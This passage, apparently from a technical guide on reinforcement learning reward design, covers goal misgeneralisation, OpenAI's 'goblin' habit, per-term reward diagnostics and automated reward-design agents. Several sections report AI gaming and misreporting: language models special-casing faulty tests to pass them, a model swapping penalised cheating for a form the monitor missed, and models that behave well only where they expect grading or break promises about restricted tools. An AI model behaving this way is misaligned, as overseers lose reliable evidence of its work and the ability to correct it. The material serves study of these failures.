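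The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive, and in CoinRun 2% was enough to make a large difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels with the highest *regret*, where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese then meets many mazes with the cheese somewhere else. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind led to less goal misgeneralisation than training on random levels, though not in every case. The approach requires that the designer can generate levels where the goals conflict and that the reward is correct in those levels.

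The substitute goal need not match the real one perfectly in training. Shah and colleagues trained agents with a reward of 1 for each apple collected and −1 for each collision with a monster. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes long after it had destroyed the monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. The reward had no shield term for a designer to cut, because the agent had learned the value of shields from the collisions they prevented.

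PPO's learned estimate of the return may not show what the agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues examined this estimate in their PPO-trained agents, using 950 images from CoinRun. The estimate was highest at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The estimate also didn't match the policy's behaviour. It peaked at the wall where the coin usually stood, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases.

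### What remains of an old goal

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to the old goal when the designer rewards a new one. They trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and 96 then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pair.

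The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. These scores showed that agents still valued features of the first goal after training on the second, even features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second goal, and they valued the new feature much less.

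Brown and Young explain this with a model in which a few hidden values determine the agent's choices and training adjusts them. In a simplified version, each feature has a weight, an object's pull is the sum of its features' weights, and training stops once the rewarded object's pull reaches 4. An agent trained on red crosses ends with a weight of 2 for red and 2 for cross. When the reward moves to red rings, a red ring already has a pull of 2 from its colour. Training therefore adds only 2 more, 1 to red and 1 to ring, and leaves the weight for cross at 2.

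| Feature | After training on red crosses | After further training on red rings | Trained only on red rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The retrained agent finds red rings as reliably as the agent that never saw a cross. But when a blue cross and a blue ring appear together, their pulls are 2 and 1, so by the softmax rule the retrained agent chooses the cross 73% of the time. A larger reward for red rings wouldn't change the weight for cross, because no cross appears during retraining. The weight could still change if crosses did appear, so this isn't plasticity loss.

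It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to follow. Brown and Young found that shape mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The two experiments used different networks and objects, but the reward did not favour colour or shape in either.

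### A habit that spread beyond its reward

Goal misgeneralisation usually shows up when situations change. A reward can also create a habit that spreads to situations where the reward never applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation of one such case, in which its models began to talk about goblins. In November 2025, after the launch of the language model GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal tics, which found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%.

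The numbers seemed harmless until GPT-5.4 used the words much more. This time OpenAI traced most of the uses to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The instructions explained part of this, but use of the word also seemed to be growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected training. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

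OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions also rose without them. During training, mentions with and without the instructions grew by nearly the same proportion. A shared preference would produce this pattern. If training adds the same amount to a model's preference for a rare word whatever the instructions, the word's frequency rises by the same factor everywhere, for example from 1% to 2% in one setting and from 0.01% to 0.02% in another. A network rewarded only under a certain condition may therefore not learn to limit the behaviour to that condition.

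OpenAI's reuse of the model's own outputs probably helped the habit spread. Some of the playful answers that earned reward mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used model outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and this made the model even more likely to mention creatures. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs also appeared, but most of those uses were legitimate.

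The reward favoured goblins in the Nerdy setting, so the fault there was in the specification. In ordinary conversations no reward favoured them, so the fault was in the learning. Removing the Nerdy reward corrects the specification but does not directly change the habit elsewhere. Answers with and without goblins then score the same on average, so updates leave the habit as it is. Reducing it requires training against it, such as with a penalty in ordinary conversations or examples without the word.

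OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that mentioned them. The results are not a clean test of removing a reward, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet its use of creature words rose again compared with GPT-5.4. That fits a habit that persists after its reward is removed, but the reward and the unfiltered examples may still have shaped part of GPT-5.5's training. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after March, but OpenAI attributes this to retiring the personality, which took a set of instructions out of use, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of the reward. OpenAI also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to talk about goblins, which can hide a habit without removing it.

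For a clean test, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the same model on the same fine-tuning data, use the Nerdy reward for only one of them, and count mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations with each. Nothing in its account suggests that it did so.

### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

Training can also strengthen a habit that appears in none of the rewarded answers. Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave the language model GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had several test cases, one of them wrong. The model could pass every test only by cheating, which meant writing special code for the wrong case. When the prompt urged it to pass the tests at any cost, it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and trained the model to reproduce them without the prompt that encouraged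 cheating.

The trained model cheated significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. A model trained on its honest answers with the prompt unchanged cheated less. In CoinRun the test levels differ from the training levels, but here the training and test problems came from the same source and every final answer in training was correct.

The difference was in the reasoning before the answers. In half of the honest examples the reasoning mentioned the tests, in 32% it included an intention to pass them, and in 20% it identified a test as wrong. Some of it included the option of writing special code and a decision against it. Training reinforced the whole text, so the model learned to think about passing the tests even when nobody had asked it to. A penalty on cheating would have had no effect on these examples, because none of them contained any cheating.

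The experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, but policy-gradient methods have the same weakness when they assign a single advantage value to an entire answer. Azarbal and colleagues don't think this is why leading models cheat today, and they tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it.

One reader of the post suspected that some cheating solutions had slipped through the filter. Azarbal replied that the researchers had found two or three by hand and removed them, and that the effect had first appeared in the multiple-choice version, where no judgement was needed. Another reader questioned the claim that honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on examples that all cheated. The ordinary training had kept the prompt that urged cheating, so the model may have learned to cheat only when told to.

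A third found that the effect depends on how much a model cheats to begin with. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. In each model, however, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

The most useful experiment still to be run is to train on the answers without the reasoning. If the extra cheating disappeared, the written reasoning would be the cause. Another reader pointed out that strengthening a line of written reasoning may not strengthen the computation that produced it. An update makes the text more likely through whatever change in the weights is easiest, which may involve a different computation.

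### A habit, or attention to the grader

The policies described so far have learned habits. A policy may instead infer which actions earn reward and take them. Suppose only the left of two levers gives reward, and then only the right one does. A network that has settled on the left lever and sees only the levers needs many weight updates to switch. A network that also receives its recent rewards, and that trains while the rewarded lever keeps changing, can learn to switch after a few unrewarded pulls. After training, it can do this with its weights frozen.

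An agent that receives its rewards as input may still not learn to act on them. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and could observe its past rewards. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite accumulating negative rewards.

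A language model can learn about its grader, the program or model that scores its answers, from text as well as from experience. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for *reward-seeking*, the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to reward-seeking, because the model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

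The test changes the belief and observes whether the behaviour follows.

1. The researchers choose two styles that exclude each other, such as two ways of building a list in the programming language Python, a for-loop and a more compact form called a list comprehension.
2. They write articles, textbook pages and similar documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers for-loops.
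3. They write a matching set with the preferences swapped, and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses list comprehensions.

The *grader gap* is how often the model writes list comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader favours them, minus how often it does so in the copy that believes the grader favours for-loops. If the rates are 80% and 20%, the gap is 60 points. A model that writes list comprehensions 95% of the time out of habit does so in both copies, so its gap is close to zero. The experiment includes a second authority because a model that learns only the grader's preference might infer that users share it. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences lets the researchers tell which one the model follows.

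To validate the measure, they applied it to models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to exploit flawed rewards. One, based on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for a weaker example based on the model Kimi K2.5. They also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the gaps correctly showed whom each copy had learned to please. Since even the original model had a gap of 33 points, a gap is easier to interpret when compared with another model's.

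Højmark and colleagues then tested successive versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Whether it kept its word depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded late in training than it had early on.

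A habit and a reward-seeking policy should respond differently to the same change.

| Change | A habit | A reward-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns from documents that the grader's preference has changed | the behaviour stays | the behaviour follows the new preference |
| The designer edits the reward, but training samples never contain the alternative | the behaviour stays | the behaviour can change if the model learns of the edit in some other way |
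| The designer penalises the behaviour wherever the grader can see it | updates weaken the behaviour, perhaps elsewhere too | the behaviour may stop only where the model expects the grader to look |
| The model believes that nobody is grading | the behaviour stays | the behaviour may return to what it was before the edit |

After an ordinary reward edit, a habit that persists can therefore look like a specification fault, and a reward-seeking policy that responds at once can look fixed. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only a reward-seeking model's beliefs about what earns reward, because it behaves just like a well-intentioned model while it is being graded. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the designer has to measure how often the bad behaviour occurs both where the model expects grading and where it doesn't.

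## Measuring each reward term's effect inside a run

A designer can learn a good deal from a failed training run before starting another. The easiest step is to log every reward term separately, because the total can hold steady while its parts move in opposite directions, as happened with Verma's search agent. The symptom chart in Verma's handbook lists the separate reward terms as the first thing to check when reward rises while test results fall.

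For each term, the log needs the mean and the spread across samples (with GRPO, across answers to the same prompt).

| Mean of the term during training | Spread across samples | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| flat | zero | the learner gets no signal from the term |
| flat | large | the learner gets a signal, but normalisation or another term overrides it, or the policy is still changing too slowly to notice |
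| improving, while the behaviour stays | any | the term doesn't measure what the designer has in mind |

Ward and colleagues' puzzle-solving model, which swapped a penalised form of cheating for one that the monitor missed, fits the last row.

### Reward reflection

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built this kind of log into a system that designs rewards automatically. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as code, the system trains a policy on each in a simulator, and GPT-4 then writes 16 more based on the best one. This goes on for five rounds. Between rounds GPT-4 receives a text summary that Ma and colleagues call *reward reflection*. It lists the value of every reward term and the task score at intervals during training, plus the maximum, mean and minimum of each. GPT-4 also receives three rules for reading it:

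- If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward function.
- If a term's value stays nearly the same throughout, the learner can't optimise the term as written. Change its scale, rewrite it or drop it.
- If one term is much larger than the others, rescale it.

When GPT-4 received only the task score, without the summary, the average result on a set of standard robot tasks was 28.6% lower. The summary therefore helped, but the comparison can't show which rule caused the improvement.

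One published example shows how hard it is to interpret a reward term that stays nearly flat during training. A simulated humanoid earned one reward for speed and another for keeping its torso high. The speed term rose from about 1 to over 200, while the posture term stayed between 3.02 and 3.33. GPT-4 concluded that posture had little effect and rescaled both terms. Each term was the exponential of a measurement, and GPT-4 now divided speed by 5 and height by 10 before taking the exponential. Based on the logged values, the posture term's range fell from about 0.31 to 0.01. The speed term's range shrank by a larger factor, so the posture term's range rose from roughly 0.1% of the speed term's to 0.6%. The humanoid's score improved from 3.79 to 4.37, but GPT-4 had also added a penalty for using energy, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rescaling.

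The other example is a robot hand that had to turn an object to a target orientation, with a single reward term for how close the object was to it. After the first checkpoint, this term stayed between 0.30 and 0.34. The average number of successes in a row still rose from 0.83 to 8.83, and no other term could have taught the hand, so this term was useful even though it looks useless by the second rule. It probably stayed flat because the simulator sets a new target after each success, so a hand that reaches its targets faster is just as often far from the next one.

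GPT-4 kept the term and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. As coded, the penalty is largest just above the speed limit and falls to less than 1% of that half a unit higher, so it hardly discourages fast spinning. The best score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. A higher score after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit worked as intended.

Reward reflection also leaves out how much each reward term varies across samples. A flattery penalty that averages −0.5 throughout training gives the same flat curve whether or not the answers to each prompt differ in how much they flatter.

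### One value function per term

A log of rewards shows what the agent received, but the designer usually wants to know which terms its choices depend on. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a way to measure this. It applies to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy together with a second network, the critic. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the return that follows an action under the current policy. Ordinarily it learns one number for the whole reward, so the terms are mixed together. The decomposed version changes three steps:

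1. The critic gets one output for each reward term.
2. Each output learns to predict the return from its own term, using the algorithm's usual update.
3. To improve the policy, the algorithm adds the outputs together, each multiplied by its term's weight, and uses the total as it normally would.

This works because the total return is a sum over time steps of a sum over terms, and the order of adding makes no difference. If term i has weight wᵢ, then

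Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + w_mQ_m(s, a)

These are the decomposed values at the gate in the garden, where the flower term is −1 for stepping on the bed and its weight is the size of the penalty.

| Route | Delivery value | Flower value | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the bed | 8.1 | −0.9 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Round the bed | 6.6 | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The critic predicts each reward term's return separately and the weights are applied afterwards, so changing a weight doesn't make the critic out of date. A single critic that predicted the weighted total would have to relearn its estimates after every change.

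When MacGlashan and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic to this method, their simplest version learned worse than the original on eight standard control tasks. One reason was that soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. If one critic estimates 5 and 1 for two reward terms and the other estimates 3 and 4, their totals are 6 and 7, so the lower total is 6. Taking the lower estimate for each term separately gives 3 + 1 = 4, which is too pessimistic. They fixed this by using all the estimates from whichever critic has the lower total.

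They also added a method for balancing conflicting updates to the network. With both changes, the decomposed algorithm slightly outperformed the original overall, but on one task its training speed fell from 174 steps per second to 26. Without the balancing method, it ran at 142 steps per second and mostly matched the original, except on a four-legged robot called Ant.

### Influence, and two ways to have little of it

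*Influence* measures how far the agent's chosen action would shift if one reward term were left out. Suppose the delivery robot chooses a speed a between 0 and 10, and its critic has learned three values: −4(a − 8)² for punctuality, −0.1(a − 2)² for quietness, and 50 for holding the parcel upright, which it does at any speed. The total is highest at a speed of 7.85.

| Term | Its value at the best speed | Best speed without it | Shift |
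|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | −0.1 | 2.00 | 5.85 |
| Quietness | −3.4 | 8.00 | 0.15 |
| Parcel upright | 50 | 7.85 | 0 |

Quietness has little influence because punctuality outweighs it. Multiplying the quietness weight by 100 would bring the best speed down to 3.7. The parcel term has no influence at any weight because its value is the same whatever the robot does. To give it influence, the designer would have to make it depend on the robot's actions. The table also shows that a term's size is a poor guide to its influence. The parcel term makes up most of the logged reward but has no effect on the best speed, while punctuality almost entirely determines the best speed even though it contributes almost nothing to the reward there.

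Finding the best policy without each term would take a training run per term, so MacGlashan and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the direction in which the next update would push the action with the direction it would take if the term were missing:

influence of term i = λ · ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

Here λ is a step size, ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, and Q₋ᵢ is the total without term i. The two totals differ only by wᵢQᵢ, so the influence is λ times the term's weight times the slope of its own value. Dividing a term's influence by the sum over all terms gives its share.

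At a speed of 5, the slopes are 24 for punctuality and 0.6 for quietness, so the shares are 98% and 2%. At the best speed of 7.85, where the slopes must cancel, both are 1.17 and each share is 50%. The shortcut is therefore most informative while the policy is still changing, because no term's share can exceed half once the policy settles on the best action inside its allowed range.

A reward term's average influence over many states can also mislead. MacGlashan and colleagues examined one attempt at Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a simulated two-legged robot crosses ground with pits and other obstacles. The reward for forward progress had more influence than the penalty for falling during nearly all of the attempt. The penalty had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit, and again when it got stuck and stood still to avoid falling. A designer who dropped the penalty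 because its average influence was low would lose its effect in those situations.

### Three diagnoses

In Lunar Lander, an agent has to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the critic's predicted return for each reward term with the return the trained agent collected. Most of the predictions matched, but near the end of each episode the prediction for the landing reward went flat while the true return kept rising. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the critic has to give the same prediction at every step.

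They added an observation that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. To test it, they recorded 2,000 episodes from the existing policy and trained two new critics on them, one with the extra observation and one without. On 200 further landings, the extra observation cut the critic's typical error over the last 25 steps from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised its correlation with the true return from 0.52 to 0.996. The original error is plausible, because if a reward of 100 arrives after 25 steps and the discount is 0.99, the true return climbs from about 78 to 100, and the best constant prediction has a typical error of about 6.4. The test did not require a new policy, and changing the landing reward's weight could not have removed the error.

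The second diagnosis used the fact that a penalty can never have a positive value. After the agent learned to land, its estimates for the crash penalty wavered around zero and were often positive, which is an error in the critic regardless of whether the reward is well designed. MacGlashan and colleagues capped the estimates' training targets at zero and added a loss term for positive predictions, which kept the estimates negative. They had shrunk the replay buffer from a million records to 20,000 to make the problem more pronounced, and the correction did not improve the policy's performance. The check takes almost no work, and it applies to any term whose limits the designer knows. For example, a flower penalty of 3 that can occur only once per delivery must have a value between −3 and 0.

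The third case is closest to the problem designers usually face. Early in training on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the robot often learned to stand still. The penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for forward progress. The predicted return from progress was close to zero, which meant the critic was predicting no forward movement. An untrained robot falls often and hardly ever walks, so it learns about the penalty long before the reward.

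MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1. Over the first 200,000 updates, these robots made significantly more forward progress than robots trained with a constant weight of 1, with 10 trials in each group. The final specification was the same in both groups, so standing still was a learning fault. The schedule is worth checking before copying. According to the paper's text, the weight returns to its full value after about a million updates, but the paper's formula and settings would bring it to 0.96 after about 5,000.

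### What influence cannot predict

The most important limit that MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge is that the estimates describe the current policy. Putting a new weight into the sum shows how that policy would score, not what the agent would do after retraining. The difference is harmless in the garden, because the robot makes only one choice, at the gate, but it matters a great deal in the grid with a pit worth 5. Whichever move the trained agent makes first from the start, it still ends up in a pit, so the goal term's value is zero for every move, and so is its influence. Raising the goal's reward from 10 to 1,000 would therefore leave the forecast unchanged, even though the optimal policy heads for the goal at either value.

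The estimates are also limited by the agent's experience. If the robot never takes the detour, the critic's prediction for it is a guess. MacGlashan and colleagues also note that the reward has to be a weighted sum of several terms and that the method suits algorithms that learn a Q-function. GRPO, for example, does not learn a Q-function.

For GRPO, the nearest equivalent is to take a saved group of answers and recompute the advantages with one term left out. Suppose two answers are correct and two are wrong, one answer in each pair is flattering, and the reward subtracts 0.2 for flattery. With the penalty, the average advantage is 0.17 for plain answers, −0.17 for flattering ones and 0.85 for correct ones. Without it, the plain and flattering averages are both zero. The penalty therefore has a fifth of the influence of correctness, and the flattering correct answer still gets an advantage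 of 0.68.

Later work uses the decomposition for training as well as diagnosis. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, learns a value for each reward term and updates each part of the robot's action using only the terms that part can affect.

### Agents that read the logs and watch the videos

Several systems from 2026 automate the diagnosis. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested simple numerical rules on small grid worlds. A language model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it for 500 episodes, and a program checks for warning signs. If the average reward exceeds 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, it may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If reward and success are both below 0.1, the bonuses may be too weak. The language model then revises the function, up to three times.

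On a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3% with no added rewards to 97.6%. But a fixed list of common mistakes in the prompt produced much of the gain without any measurements from the run. After correcting for multiple tests, Wang and colleagues found no significant benefit from revising in any of six comparisons where the first attempt and the revisions had the same instructions. The rules also raised false alarms on tasks where robots run, which have no success rate to compare with the reward.

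A problem that is obvious on video may not show up in the numbers. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that works like Eureka but also shows recordings of the trained policy to a model that can interpret video. That model divides the task into subtasks, scores each from 0 to 1, and explains what went wrong. In one task, a humanoid had to push a package with both hands, but it learned to lean its torso against the box. It still delivered the package, so the success rate didn't reveal the problem. The model identified the leaning, noted that the log showed a weak hand-contact term, and rewrote the reward so that forward motion counted only while both hands touched the box.

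Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, using the same language model and training budget for both. They used a separate model, GPT-4.1, to rate how well the final policies followed the instructions, based on videos of the policies.

| Tasks | Followed instructions, Eureka | Followed instructions, RDA | Success rate, Eureka | Success rate, RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with a robot arm at a table | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
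| 4 with a humanoid | 0.47 | 0.70 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.42 |

On two tasks studied in more detail, adding the video analysis raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 0.55 to 0.83. The ratings favour RDA by design, though, because it selects rewards using one model's judgement of videos and is then rated by another model's judgement of videos. The simulator's success rates are a more neutral measure, and they differ little between methods across the two benchmarks. Term statistics seem to be enough when success and good behaviour coincide, and video helps when a policy can succeed in an unwanted way. RDA also failed on a basketball task, where the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from exploring throws, much as the falling penalty kept the walker still.

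Sometimes the reward is the wrong thing to revise. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 19 tasks, such as a handstand or a sad walk, on four simulated robots, and had 57 people rate videos of the results from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.10 when the model could revise only the reward. It was 3.60 when the model first wrote a reference motion for the robot to imitate and trained once, and 3.97 when it could then revise the motion, the reward or both after watching the policy.

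The reward-only version could use three times as much training as the single run with a reference motion, so lack of training doesn't explain its low rating. But it had no reference motion, and it tried only four reward functions per task, compared with 80 in one of Eureka's original searches. The result is therefore better evidence of the value of a reference motion than of the limits of revising rewards. The gain from 3.60 to 3.97 isolates the effect of revision better, and it came from three of the four robots.

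Li and colleagues also describe how the agent can locate a fault from recordings by comparing the task, the reference motion, the joint positions that the policy commands, and the positions that the joints reach. In one case, a robot dog had to walk with high steps, and its reference was a trot with two feet in the air at a time. The policy couldn't reproduce the trot without the robot's rear legs giving way. The agent changed the reference so that one foot moved at a time. Reweighting the imitation reward could not have made that change.

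*FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change the observations, the learning algorithm and its settings as well as the reward. On a task where a simulated hand carries a ball to a target, its best design succeeded in 97.1% of attempts and Eureka's in none. FARL's search used almost four times as many training steps in total as Eureka's, though each final policy trained for the same 5 million steps. In a separate comparison on a task with a key and a door, changing only the learning algorithm and its settings raised success from 20% to 100%, so the reward had not been at fault.

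The same experiments show the risk of judging a design by its early logs. Jin and colleagues trained three designs for the key task for 300,000 steps. One succeeded 79.9% of the time after 75,000 steps but only 5.2% at the end. Another started at 8.0% and reached 99.5% after 150,000 steps. For this reason, FARL keeps training some designs that perform poorly early on, and its agent has to predict the effect of a proposed change before testing it.

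## Experiments that separate the causes

Logs from a single run can suggest a cause but seldom confirm one. To confirm it, the designer has to change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes. The seven steps below are roughly in order of increasing effort. Suppose the designer has added a penalty, retrained, and found that the behaviour rate hasn't fallen by more than chance would explain.

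### Step 1: check the reward that the learner receives

The designer writes one example that clearly shows the behaviour, works out its score by hand, and then scores it with the code that the training run calls, including any clipping and normalisation. If the two scores differ, that code is probably at fault.

The rest of the system can fail even when the score is correct. Verma lists faults that leave the reward curve flat without any error message. In one, the updated weights never reach the program that generates the answers, so every new answer still comes from the old policy. Comparing the probabilities that the trainer and the generating program give to the same answer would reveal this.

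The training reward can also differ from the rule in the test. *R²PO* (2026) describes a reward that only required a language model to put tags around its reasoning and its answer, while the test script rejected any output that repeated a tag. Between steps 2,500 and 3,000 of ordinary GRPO training, the test scores became erratic because the model had learned to add extra reasoning blocks, which the training reward did not penalise.

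A short trial run can check the whole training system at once. The designer temporarily rewards something the policy already does about half the time, such as writing answers longer than its usual median. Behaviour that occurs this often is the easiest to shift, so answers should lengthen within a few dozen updates. If they don't, the problem is in the training system, and changing the penalty won't help.

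Catalogues of past mistakes help in deciding what else to check. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) includes programs that never explore or explore at a poor rate. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues built on that catalogue in *μPRL* (2024), finding 48 types of fault after going through 2,787 items from GitHub and question-and-answer sites. Several match causes in earlier sections, such as a shaping potential that isn't zero at the end of an episode, too few training iterations, and exploration that fades too fast. The list also includes both missing and unnecessary reward normalisation.

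Two people labelled each item, and at first they often disagreed about the fault. Their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually reject data below 0.67, and it rose to 0.93 after discussion. If experts who can read the code and the accepted answer disagree this much, a designer's first guess about a stalled run deserves little trust. But the catalogue doesn't show how common each cause is after a reward edit. Thomas and colleagues kept only questions with code and an accepted answer, which leaves out faults that nobody solved. None of the eight main categories is lost plasticity.

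### Step 2: score saved examples under the whole objective

Next, the designer applies Ng's helicopter test by scoring saved examples of the wanted and the unwanted behaviour under the full objective. If the policy never shows the wanted behaviour, the designer can write an example. If the unwanted behaviour scores at least as high as the best wanted example, the specification is probably at fault. Otherwise, the fault is probably in the learning.

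The comparison should use whole episodes, because single scores can mislead. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid, where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal square. When they gave the network a handmade situation with the goal removed, it returned about 1 instead of 0. It had apparently learned to give a reward whenever no goal was visible, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

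In a second grid with two goals, one goal always remained visible, so the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else. A policy trained on these scores did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even though the scores look badly wrong, because reaching a goal still earned the highest score.

Comparing only the wanted and unwanted behaviour can also miss a fault. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores success from camera images. Robometer gave high scores to successes and to attempts that opened the wrong drawer, but low scores to most other failures. Over five runs, success rose by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete,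 success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

Both can rise because, as shown earlier, the best policy under a drift penalty multiplies each outcome's starting share by e^(score/β) and then rescales. The starting shares below are close to those in the drawer experiment, but the scores are invented.

| Drift penalty β | Success (score 0.80) | Wrong drawer (score 0.75) | Other failures (score 0.10) |
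|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 0.6% | almost 0 |

Success has the highest score throughout, but the share of wrong-drawer attempts more than doubles as they replace low-scoring failures, and they disappear only when the drift penalty is very weak. The designer therefore has to score everything the policy does now, including attempts that show neither behaviour.

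Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that uses only attempts by the untrained policy. An outcome should become more common if it scores higher, on average, than the attempts it can replace. They also tried the check on a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy. Before training, they predicted that only one of three arrangements of the cubes would lead to more stacking of the decoy. The rate of decoy stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, but it can't predict anything about a behaviour that the starting policy never shows.

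### Step 3: make sure the wanted behaviour appears in training

If the wanted behaviour scores best, the designer keeps training the same network on the new reward but adds demonstrations or starts some episodes partway through the wanted behaviour. In some experiments, adding a few scripted examples or moving a coin in 2% of levels was enough to change the behaviour.

The right method depends on the learner. Suppose some of the robot's deliveries start on the detour, one step past the gate. Q-learning then learns the value of the detour, so a single chance step onto it from the gate is enough to raise the estimate for that move. A policy-gradient learner learns much less from these episodes because they contain no choice at the gate. There, the designer has to start episodes at the gate, force the first move, and include that move in the update. Similarly, supplying a plain opening sentence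 for a language model doesn't directly teach it to write plain openings if the update skips the supplied words.

Demonstrations can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the reward, since many methods train the network to copy them. Training on the same demonstrations with the old reward controls for this. If the behaviour changes only with the new reward, the added term works and the policy had lacked examples.

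The logs may show whether this step is worth trying. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes a way to estimate which of the two is limiting an agent. A rough version is to compare the best recorded episodes with the policy's average, scoring both under the new reward. If the best episodes score much higher, the agent has already found something better and hasn't adopted it, so more exposure is unlikely to help. In a highly random environment, however, the best episodes may only be lucky.

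### Steps 4 and 5: train longer, then train a fresh network

Longer training is easy to try but hard to interpret when it fails, because a settled policy may need more updates to change than it took to train. The designer should decide beforehand how many extra updates to run, and track the probability of the wanted behaviour instead of waiting for it to appear in samples.

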